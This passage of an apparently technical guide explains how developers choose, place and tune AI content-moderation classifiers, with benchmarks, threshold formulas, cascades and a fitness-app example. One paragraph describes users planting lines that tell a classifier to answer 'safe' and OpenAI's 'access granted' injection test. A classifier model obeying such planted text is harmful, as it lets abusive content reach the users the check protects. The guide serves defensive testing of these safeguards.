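| GLiGuard | Fastino Labs | 0.3B | 2026 | Its makers have yet to test other lists |
| Iris Content Guard | Reflection | 28.7B | 2026 | No |

IBM's Granite Guardian is another established family. Zaratiana and colleagues cite it as evidence that smaller language models can work well as safety classifiers.

Language coverage ranges from English alone for Iris Content Guard to 12 trained languages for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, plus roughly 140 more that LabIndex lists as working without specific training. A model that covers many languages may not work equally well in all of them. Llama Guard 4 did noticeably worse on Chinese prompts than on English ones in tests by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but these are for exam questions, not content classification.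 The 20B model, at medium reasoning effort, scored 81.2 in Spanish and 49.8 in Yoruba.

Licenses also affect how developers can use guard models. OpenAI and Reflection released theirs under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, and *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version of Shieldstral converted for Apple devices, lists the same license. Meta and Google attach their own terms to Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that develops open-source safety software, prefers models whose licenses allow commercial use and don't restrict what users do with the output. A company that finds CSAM may have to include a classifier's result in a report, and some licenses would restrict that.

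### Models that read a written policy

A model trained on only one set of rules may keep applying them whatever the developer's policy says. To prevent this, teams that build policy-reading models train them on examples where the right answer depends on the policy. For YuFeng-XGuard, Alibaba's team started with labeled messages and had another language model invent rules that added a category or widened an existing one, so the correct label for the same message could change. Nandwana and colleagues combined several public datasets but kept each one's categories and definitions. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) report in *CoPE* that their 9B model, trained to interpret policies rather than memorize them, matched or beat far larger models in seven areas of harm. It runs on a single consumer GPU.

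OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in a separate channel, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI based the model on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

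OpenAI tested the models in three ways. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a message only if it gave the right label under every policy. The other two tests used OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022 and ToxicChat, a public set of messages to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
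|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the base model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the base model | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scoring behind the 46.3% figure is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right for only 48% of messages. The extra training raised the base models' scores on this test by 11 to 14 points. Gains on the public tests were smaller, and GPT-5 did slightly better than either safeguard model on ToxicChat. The 20B model scores so close to the 120B model that a small developer has little reason to pay for the larger one. But OpenAI wrote the policies for all three tests, and the tests don't measure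 how well the models follow a policy written by an amateur.

The models are slow, and they can perform worse than a classifier trained on enough examples. OpenAI mentions tens of thousands of examples in its technical report, but says in its user guide that a classifier trained on thousands will likely do better. It recommends training a classifier for "more complex risks" and using gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects, but many harms are both complex and nuanced. The number of labeled examples a developer has may be a more useful guide. The two people behind the fitness app might have 50, far too few to train a good classifier. A policy-reading model also suits a new harm whose definition is still changing, or a job where a clear explanation matters more than a quick answer.

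OpenAI says that adding more policies to one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", so an app with ten rules may do better with several separate checks. With Shieldstral, separate checks are necessary anyway to find out which rule a message broke. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to run Shieldstral ten times on each post, once per harm label.

OpenAI warns that the written reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. Moderators can use it to see why a rule might be unclear, but they should check it before copying it into a notice to a user. Guard models in general are poor at identifying the words that justify their verdicts. When Wu and colleagues tested this, the best model scored below 15% for overlap with the reference answers, even though its verdicts were mostly right.

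Users may also try to give the classifier orders, for example by adding a line that tells it to answer "safe". OpenAI tested a similar trick, in which a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The 20B safeguard model scored 0.512 out of 1, and its base model scored 0.639. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting and considers such tricks less important for a tool that users don't talk to directly. But the tool still classifies messages that users write, so developers should include such attempts in their own tests.

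### Writing a policy the model can apply

The user guide, which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the line. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model can handle about 10,000.

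Detailed policies seem to help other models too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a short description. Two small language models classified content more accurately with these drafts than with definitions alone, and in several subjects the drafts were competitive with sections written by experts.

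The following example is an illustration, and the labels come from reading the rules, not from running a model. Suppose the fitness app's first policy is a single sentence: "Block messages that promote unhealthy dieting." A fuller version might read:

> Instructions: Label the user's message 1 (violates), 0 (allowed) or 2 (needs human review). Return only the number.\
> Definitions: "Severe restriction" means eating less than 1,200 calories a day or going without food for more than 24 hours. "Help" means a plan, tips or encouragement.\
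> Label 1: The user asks for help with severe restriction, for themselves or anyone else, including as a joke or a story.\
> Label 0: The user describes severe restriction, asks about its dangers or wants to stop, without asking for help to restrict.\
> Label 2: The user asks for help with severe restriction and says that a doctor or dietitian prescribed it. Label 2 takes priority over label 1.\
> Examples: "Plan me a three-day water fast" is 1. "Is 1,000 calories a day dangerous?" is 0. "I skipped dinner again and feel awful" is 0. "My dietitian set me 900 a day, what's for lunch?" is 2.

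| Message | Under the one-sentence rule | Under the fuller policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Write me a week of meals at 600 calories a day." | Unclear: the user is asking for a diet, not promoting one | 1: asks for a plan below 1,200 calories |
| "I lived on 600 calories a day last year and I'm scared I'm slipping back. What should I have for dinner?" | Unclear: a model might react to the number | 0: describes restriction and wants to avoid it |
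| "My doctor has put me on 800 calories a day for eight weeks. Which soups fit?" | Unclear: the diet may be unhealthy or may be treatment | 2: asks for help with a prescribed diet |

The one-sentence rule doesn't define "promote" or "unhealthy", so different models may apply it differently. The fuller policy settles all three cases, but anyone can claim to have a doctor's approval and turn a 1 into a 2, which gives the two people running the app more to review. The second user gets label 0 but may need a helpline number, so the app needs another rule. The developer should also check the 1,200-calorie limit with a dietitian. The policy will need different wording if the app also applies it to the chatbot's answers, because a plan of black coffee, an apple and a small salad may not mention calories.

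### Ready-made policies for teenagers

In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of policies that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their six subjects: gory violence, explicit sexual material, unhealthy body ideals and habits, risky stunts and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted products or services. The outside organizations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped decide what to cover and how to handle borderline cases. The fitness app could adapt the policy on body ideals if it has teenage users, and the homework app from the previous section could use most of the set.

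OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes test messages for each policy and tells developers to run them before releasing any change to the policy's wording, so that they can measure the effect. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal rules. The policies also work on one piece of content at a time, so they are poorly suited to harms that build up over many conversations. Everyone.ai has since written a separate policy on risks such as overreliance.

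OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard through ROOST's Model Community, where developers share policies, tests and advice on open safety models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in 2025 with $27 million. ROOST's praise for the model therefore comes from a partner that OpenAI helped create. But ROOST has been open about the model's limits. After a hackathon with 75 participants in December 2025, Chang, Jernite and Shen wrote in *Open Collaboration in Action* that even strong models like this one are not perfect for every context. One team had tested non-English policies and prompts for humanitarian work, and raised questions about the languages in the model's training data.

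ROOST also makes free software to use alongside a model. Its rules engine, Osprey, can handle simple cases with fixed rules and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. A separate console, Coop, supports human review.

### Hosted or self-run

Developers who run a guard model themselves can check messages on machines they control. This meaningfully improves privacy if the app's main model runs there too. The fitness app already sends every message to a provider to get an answer, so running its own guard model would only avoid sharing those messages with a second company.

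Small apps will usually pay more to run their own model than to use a hosted service. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI, and so does Shieldstral. At a hypothetical rental price of $0.50 an hour, running such a GPU all month would cost about $365. At Model Armor's price of $0.10 per million tokens, the same money would screen about 3.65 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so a self-run model cannot cost less.

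A self-run model can be faster because the message doesn't travel to another company and back, but the type of model affects speed more. Users wouldn't notice GLiGuard's 26-millisecond delay in a chat. A model that reasons before every verdict could keep them waiting, and OpenAI advises against capping such a model's output, so that it can finish.

Developers also control when the model changes. Downloaded weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, so the scores can't shift overnight as Perspective's did. But anyone else can download the weights too, so an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a private copy and send the app only those that pass. Keeping the policy text secret makes this harder, but the attacker can guess much of what a fitness app forbids. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts think OpenAI's open release may give users a false sense of security.

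Someone also has to update the software, restart the server when it fails, and replace the model when it falls behind on new slang. Mistral AI offers no hosted version of Shieldstral, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, and OpenAI doesn't offer gpt-oss-safeguard through its own API. Microsoft's catalog entry *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* suggests that developers can get the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model through Azure.

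The fitness app could use OpenAI's free endpoint for general harms and a policy-reading model for its diet rule. If neither owner wants to maintain a server, they could give the diet rule to the general-purpose model that already writes the app's answers. GPT-5 came close to the safeguard models' performance in OpenAI's tests without special training, so this is worth trying on a few hundred real messages before renting a GPU.

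## Where to place checks and how to set thresholds

### Input, output or both

After choosing a classifier, a developer has to decide whether to run it on the user's input, the model's output, or both. An input check can block a forbidden request before the model writes anything, which saves time and money. An output check catches harmful answers to innocent questions and lets through safe answers to questions that look doubtful. If someone asks the fitness app how little a person can eat in a day, an input check alone can't determine whether the model will reply with a warning or a starvation diet.

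OpenAI's inline scoring returns the model's answer with separate moderation scores for the input and output. The model generates an answer regardless of the input score, so a developer who wants to stop a request early has to send the prompt to the standalone moderation endpoint and wait for the result before calling the model.

Safety checks can flag refusals as well as harmful answers. If an app replaces every flagged answer with a stock apology, a user in distress might see the apology instead of the model's careful refusal and the helpline number it included. A guard model that detects refusals, such as GLiGuard, can help the app let them through.

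Inline scoring also doesn't cover the names, descriptions or schemas (formal definitions of inputs) of the tools a model can use, such as a search engine or a calendar. The developer normally writes these, so the gap matters mainly in apps that load tools made by other people. Inline scoring does cover what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, as long as these appear in the conversation.

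Scoring input and output separately can miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. For example, the answer "Yes, and you could skip dinner as well" looks harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's older pair of separate classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers tried to make the protected models answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five. The separate classifiers let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts, and the combined one let through 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The combined classifier also refused fewer requests in real traffic (0.038% against 0.073%), but it needed 50% more computing. The comparison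 of attack rates is rough because only two high-risk attacks got past the combined classifier and the two systems protected different Claude models.

### One message or the whole conversation

Earlier messages can matter as much as the latest prompt. A user of the fitness app might mention an eating disorder in the morning and ask in the evening for "something lighter" than a 1,300-calorie plan. Context can also show that a message is harmless, such as a threat that turns out to be a line in a story. Cunningham and colleagues gave their combined classifier the conversation as context, but their test doesn't separate the value of the earlier messages from that of the latest prompt.

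Rechecking the whole conversation after every exchange takes much more processing as the conversation grows. If each exchange has 1,000 tokens, checking 20 exchanges one by one means processing 20,000 tokens. Resending the whole conversation each time means processing 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. A developer can instead send the last few exchanges each time and check the full conversation only when a score rises or the user leaves. The app could also store a note that the user has mentioned an eating disorder and apply a lower threshold to diet questions from then on. The note would take up almost no storage, but it is sensitive health data that the developer has to protect.

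The classifier should judge the newest message, using the earlier ones as context, however much history it gets. Otherwise, one bad message early on could get every later message flagged.

### Waiting for the verdict or showing text as it streams

Most chatbots show an answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's inline scores arrive only once the full output is ready, so a developer who uses them must either hold back the whole answer or show unchecked text. At 80 tokens a second, holding back a 400-token answer would leave the user with nothing to read for five seconds.

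Built-in filters offer a compromise by checking the answer in pieces. By default, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails holds each piece until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately and scans in the background, so users may see inappropriate content before the scan catches up. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice on Azure. Azure's asynchronous filter guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 words, enough to include a one-day crash diet plan. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, if the app can remove text it has already shown. For customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, it recommends the default. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a streaming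 mode for text, in preview since May 2026.

Smaller pieces reach the user sooner, but they need more checks and give the classifier less to judge. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, which is often less than a sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that checks whole sentences. While it checks one sentence, the chatbot writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In simulations with 160-token answers split into 16 pieces, each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would have added 576 milliseconds, but with the buffer the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

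Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers. At that rate, an app with a million safe answers a day would interrupt about 74,000 of them. The benchmarks include safe answers that look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower. But a streaming check judges each answer many times, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt the answer.

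A monitor can often detect a harmful answer early. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that judges each token as it arrives. It reached at least 95% of the performance of full-answer checks after processing, on average, the first 18% of the answer. A developer who stopped checking at that point would miss an answer that turns harmful near the end.

### When the check itself fails

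Classifiers can time out, hit rate limits or go down. An app that fails open carries on without the check, and one that fails closed shows nothing until the check works again. Azure's built-in filter fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with the normal success code, and the only sign is an error message inside the filter results. Model Armor on Google's agent platform also fails open when it is unreachable or has an internal error, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, though configuration problems such as a missing permission still produce an error.

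With inline scoring, the developer decides whether the app fails open or closed when moderation can't finish. In that case, OpenAI returns an error in place of the input or output scores. Its sample code stops when it gets this error, so an app that copied it would fail closed.

Suppose an app handles a million messages a day, 0.2% of which violate its policy, and its classifier goes down for 20 minutes. If the app fails open, about 13,900 messages pass unchecked, including about 28 violations. If it fails closed, those 13,900 messages go unanswered, though almost all of them are harmless. The developer can make this choice separately for each subject. The fitness app could fail open for questions about running shoes and closed for anything that mentions calories or fasting, which a keyword rule can detect without the classifier. It should also log the unchecked messages and score them when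 the classifier is running again.

The app's code also has to tell a blocked prompt from a failed check. When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the request returns error code 400. An app that retries every error as if it were an outage will keep resending the blocked prompt, and Microsoft charges for evaluating it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The app with a million messages a day receives 2,000 violations and 998,000 acceptable messages. The table shows what a hypothetical classifier would do with them at two thresholds.

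| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations caught | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 500 |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 9,980 | 998 |
| All messages flagged | 11,780 | 2,498 |
| Precision | 15% | 60% |

At the lower threshold, wrong flags outnumber right ones by more than five to one because the 1% false positive rate applies to nearly all of the traffic. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per flag, the lower threshold would create 98 hours of work a day and the higher one 21.

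The general formula, with *v* as the share of messages that violate the policy, is:

precision = (*v* × recall) / (*v* × recall + (1 − *v*) × false positive rate)

On a benchmark where half the messages are violations, the lower threshold would have a precision of 99%. If violations were as rare as self-harm was in the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled (0.04%), its precision would be 3.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that precision measured on a benchmark will hold in an app.

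Providers aim for false positive rates well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how widely the company could use it. Their newest version refuses 0.05%, or 500 messages in a million.

### Weighing a wrong flag against a miss

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 300 more violations but wrongly flags 8,982 more acceptable messages, about 30 for each extra violation caught. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing a violation does more than about 30 times as much damage as wrongly flagging an acceptable message.

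The same reasoning works for a single message. Let *p* be the probability that it violates the policy, C_fp the cost of a wrong flag and C_fn the cost of a miss. If the app acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

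This follows from the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that a classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected cost. The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the developer doesn't have to estimate either one in absolute terms.

The owners of the fitness app might judge that failing to offer a helpline to a suicidal user is 99 times as bad as offering one needlessly. The app should then show the helpline number whenever the probability that the user is suicidal exceeds 1/100, or 1%. With profanity, a missed swear word does little damage, while blocking a customer's angry but reasonable complaint is a nuisance. If a wrong block is twice as bad as a miss, the app should block a message only when the probability of profanity exceeds 2/3, or 67%.

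The formula is easy to misapply. In a code example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a miss is weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm. A comment in the code gives the threshold as 1/5, but by the formula it should be 1/6.

The rule also needs a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if, of all the messages that get 0.7, about 70% really do violate the policy. Calibration depends on the mix of messages. On a test set where half the messages are violations, a calibrated score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. In an app where only one message in 500 is a violation, the odds for the same message shrink by a factor of 499, to 7 in favor and 1,497 against, or a probability of about 0.5%. (This assumes that violations and acceptable messages look much the same in both places.)

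OpenAI calibrates its scores to its own categories, which may not match the fitness app's policy. To see how the scores relate to their policy, the owners can sort logged messages into bands by score, label a sample from each band by hand, and count the violations. If 40 of 200 sampled messages scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 are violations, a message in that band has about a 20% chance of violating the policy. They should sample each band separately, because a random sample of 1,000 messages from an app like the one in the table would contain only about two violations.

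### Matching the action to the score

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what the app does next, so a single score can have several thresholds. The ratios below are invented to show the method. The thresholds are calibrated probabilities, and the raw scores of 0.3 and 0.7 in the fitness app's earlier settings might correspond to much lower probabilities.

| Action | Cost if wrong : harm prevented if right | Act above | Suitable use |
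|---|---|---|---|
| Log the message | 1 : 199 | 0.5% | Finding patterns and checking calibration |
| Offer help | 1 : 99 | 1% | Signs of self-harm or an eating disorder |
| Warn the user | 1 : 9 | 10% | Insults and harassment |
| Hold for review | 1 : 4 | 20% | Content that can wait, such as a public post |
| Block | 1 : 1 | 50% | Answers with dangerous instructions |
| Restrict the account | 19 : 1 | 95% | Deliberate, repeated abuse |

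A developer shouldn't choose an action from the table by score alone. A user who mentions suicide should get the helpline number at any score above 1% and should never lose their account for it. Holding content for review doesn't suit a live chat, but the fitness app could do it for a weekly plan it sends by email. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs before use wherever possible.

Account restrictions need the most caution, because false flags accumulate. With a false positive rate of 1%, a user who sends 50 acceptable messages a day will get about 15 false flags in a month. A rule that suspends anyone with three flags would suspend nearly every active user. Even at 0.1%, it would suspend about one in five of them if the errors fell at random. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a nurse who often asks about overdoses. Counting only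 violations that a human reviewer has confirmed is safer.

Developers can test such settings before they affect anyone. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests using Bedrock's record-only mode to compare filter strengths and look for mistakes before deployment.

### Cascades

A developer can limit the cost of a slow, careful classifier by running it on only some messages. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every message and passes uncertain or suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives a cost formula for choosing between language models that also applies to classifiers. The average cost per message is the cost of the cheap check, plus the share of messages escalated times the cost of the expensive check. If the cheap check costs a tenth as much as the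 expensive one, the cascade saves money as long as the cheap check settles more than a tenth of messages without escalation.

In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much computing as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore needed about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computing required to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. To reduce this, the team replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the values that Claude already computes internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system needed 3.5% of the computing that the older pair of classifiers used, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Developers who call a hosted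 model usually can't build a probe, because they have no access to its internal values, but those who run an open-weight model can.

A cascade saves less when its small first model often has low confidence, because more inputs go to the larger model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter encoder with the 8B version of YuFeng-XGuard. On the PolyGuard benchmark, the cascade escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, with F1 scores of 77.4 and 65.0 respectively. At a setting that escalated 62% of prompts and 58% of responses, the scores rose to 81.1 and 70.2.

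The stronger classifier can't catch a violation that the lightweight one has already passed. If the lightweight stage escalates 95% of violations and the stronger stage catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The loss can be much larger with unfamiliar material. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested lightweight classifiers that rely on patterns of words and characters. On prompts like those in their training data, these classifiers settled 80% of cases with high accuracy. When attacks came from sources they had not been trained on, they passed 72% as harmless with high confidence, so the stronger model never received them. Small changes to the threshold won't catch violations that score near zero. Developers can look for these misses by sending a random sample of passed messages to the stronger classifier.

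For the fitness app's diet policy, a keyword rule that escalates every message about calories, fasting or weight would be a safer first stage than OpenAI's free endpoint. The endpoint might score a 600-calorie meal plan close to zero, in which case the plan would never reach the policy-reading model.

### Scores that measure severity

Raising the threshold on a confidence score lets through the cases the classifier is least sure of, and some of these may be serious. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to score severity from 0 to 100 instead of confidence. A strict app acts at 20, a moderate one at 40 and a lenient one at 60. Developers with a small set of labeled examples can tune the threshold themselves.

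Most existing datasets label content only as safe or unsafe, so the team had a stronger language model score the training examples against written rubrics. The team then rescaled the scores so that examples labeled safe fell between 0 and 40 and those labeled unsafe fell between 40 and 100. Further training rewarded FlexGuard for giving scores close to these targets.

On its team's own benchmark of 4,000 examples, FlexGuard with tuned thresholds averaged an F1 of 81.8 for prompts across the three levels of strictness and never fell below 78.3. Qwen3Guard, also with a threshold tuned for each level, fell from 83.0 at the strict level to 67.1 at the lenient one. For responses, FlexGuard averaged 80.3 and GPT-5, which received written rules for each level, averaged 77.4. The benchmark probably favors FlexGuard, because its severity levels come from the same rubrics as FlexGuard's training scores.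 It is also entirely in English. Half of its examples are benign, so a threshold tuned on it would probably flag too much in an app where violations are rare.

A severity score can't replace *p* in the cost rule, because it isn't a probability. It can help a developer estimate C_fn, since missing an extreme case does more harm than missing a mild one.

### The dispute over over-blocking

Google warns developers that over-filtering can cause unintended harm as well as make an app less useful. Over-filtering often affects people with a good reason to raise a sensitive subject, such as a patient describing a genital symptom, a teenager asking about contraception or a novelist writing a murder. OpenAI's "violence" category covers any depiction of physical injury, so a woman's description of how her husband hurt her could trigger it. If the app then replies with a stock apology, she doesn't get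 the help she asked for.

Filters can also block ordinary work. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a user at a forensic engineering firm complained that Azure's violence filter was blocking searches of the firm's records of workplace accidents, including some involving forklifts. This is a single complaint on a support forum, and measured rates of over-blocking are better evidence of how common the problem is. But such a firm may have few options. Microsoft lets all customers adjust the severity thresholds but requires approval to turn a filter off. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and it isn't currently possible to become one.

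Defenders of strict filters can reply that a miss may do far more harm than a wrong block. The patient can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas someone who gets instructions for suicide may die. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the app minimizes expected harm by blocking content once its probability of being harmful reaches 0.1%, even though 999 out of 1,000 blocks at that probability would be wrong. This argument is persuasive for severe, irreversible harm but very weak for swearing.

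It also depends on wrong blocks doing little harm, which isn't true for the woman describing abuse or for a suicidal user who wants to talk. When both kinds of mistake do serious harm, no threshold works well, and the developer should look for more context or a gentler action. More context can reduce both kinds of mistake, as it seems to have done when Cunningham and colleagues had a classifier read answers together with their prompts. For a gentler action, the fitness app could let a user talk about self-harm, show a helpline number next to the answer, and block only answers that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it.

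## How accurate the classifiers are and how to test them

### What providers publish

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the accuracy of its moderation service in each of 13 categories as area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect.

| Subject | General category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Minors: 0.872 |
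| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic: 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent: 0.826; instructions: 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening: 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening: 0.711 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 | Violent: 0.725 |

The narrower categories score lower than the general one in every subject, and some of them cover the content a developer most wants to catch. The fitness app would use "self-harm/instructions" to block dangerous answers, and that category has the second-lowest score.

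AUPRC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so a score of 0.637 doesn't mean that the service catches 63.7% of threats or that 63.7% of its flags are right. Developers can't use it to predict how the classifier will perform at the threshold their app uses. It is most useful for comparing two classifiers on the same test set. Comparing two of OpenAI's categories is risky because AUPRC, like precision, tends to fall as violations get rarer. Threatening harassment may have scored badly partly because the test set contained few threats, but OpenAI's sheet doesn't include the share of violations in each category.

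The figures are also old, since OpenAI measured them in September 2024, and they cover only text, although six of the categories also work on images. The sheet reports better accuracy than the previous model in 40 languages but gives no figure for any of them.

Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure for Azure AI Content Safety, explaining in its *Transparency Note* that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's use and data. Customers therefore have to measure accuracy themselves, and Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category. If the filter catches 45 of 50 violations, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Fifty examples are enough to detect a filter that doesn't work but too few to show which of two decent filters is better.

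Mistral (2024) published a chart of AUPRC for nine categories when it launched its moderation service. The test set was internal, so nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement. According to Mistral's *Moderate Inputs/Outputs*, the company deprecated the model on March 31, 2026. Mistral (2026) describes the successor's performance on complex multilingual data as strong.

Outside researchers have tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor on the same data as competing tools, and developers can use the results.

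### General benchmarks

Two recent comparisons cover most of the well-known guard models. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, tested 12 models on 44,699 prompts and conversations from 11 public datasets. Wu and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,993 prompts and 5,000 responses in English and Chinese. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Guard model | Recall (ServiceNow) | False positive rate (ServiceNow) | F1 (ServiceNow) | F1, prompts (Wu) | F1, responses (Wu) |
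|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94 | 18 | 88 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 87 | 9 | 89 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, mode not stated | – | – | – | 88 | 84 |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89 | 11 | 88 | – | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 90 | 15 | 87 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86 | 14 | 85 | 87 | 81 |
| PolyGuard 8B | – | – | – | 91 | 84 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | – | – | – | 88 | 86 |
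| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68 | 5 | 79 | 73 | 66 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67 | 6 | 77 | 67 | 63 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52 | 7 | 65 | 60 | 58 |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did clearly worse than the others in both comparisons, so a developer can be fairly confident of that result. The order of the leading models is much less certain. ServiceNow produced one of the comparisons, and two closely related datasets supplied two-thirds of the samples in it.

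Qwen3Guard's loose mode has a false positive rate of 9%. In an app where one message in 500 is a violation, only 2% of the messages it flags would be actual violations. The false positive rate should be lower in ordinary use, because some of these datasets deliberately include safe messages that resemble harmful ones, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

A good score on prompts doesn't guarantee a good score on responses. Fourteen of the 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested did best on prompts. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports that a 7B multilingual guard model, trained only on that project's own data, had an F1 of 0.97 on simple prompts but 0.62 on responses, and caught only 45% of the unsafe responses. A developer who plans to check both prompts and responses should test the classifier on each.

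Hosted services tend to score lower than guard models on these public datasets. Choi and colleagues found an average F1 of 36.7% for OpenAI's service and 48.1% for Azure's on six sets of prompts, against 78.9% for Llama Guard 3. But the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the services. On the BeaverTails dataset, Choi and colleagues reported 15.7% for OpenAI's service, while Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, reported 65.4%. The two papers report nearly the same score for Llama Guard 3 (68.0% and 68.2%), so they probably handled the dataset similarly but used different thresholds or different versions of OpenAI's model. Either figure could mislead a developer who doesn't know the settings.

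Content guards also do little better than guessing when they judge the actions of AI agents. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard correctly judged 54.7% of action sequences on average, compared with 46.5% for Llama Guard 3.

### Finance, medicine and law

Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items (964 from finance, 771 from medicine and 540 from law) to measure how often technical language causes a general classifier to miss a harmful request.

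| Classifier | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3% | 92.7% |

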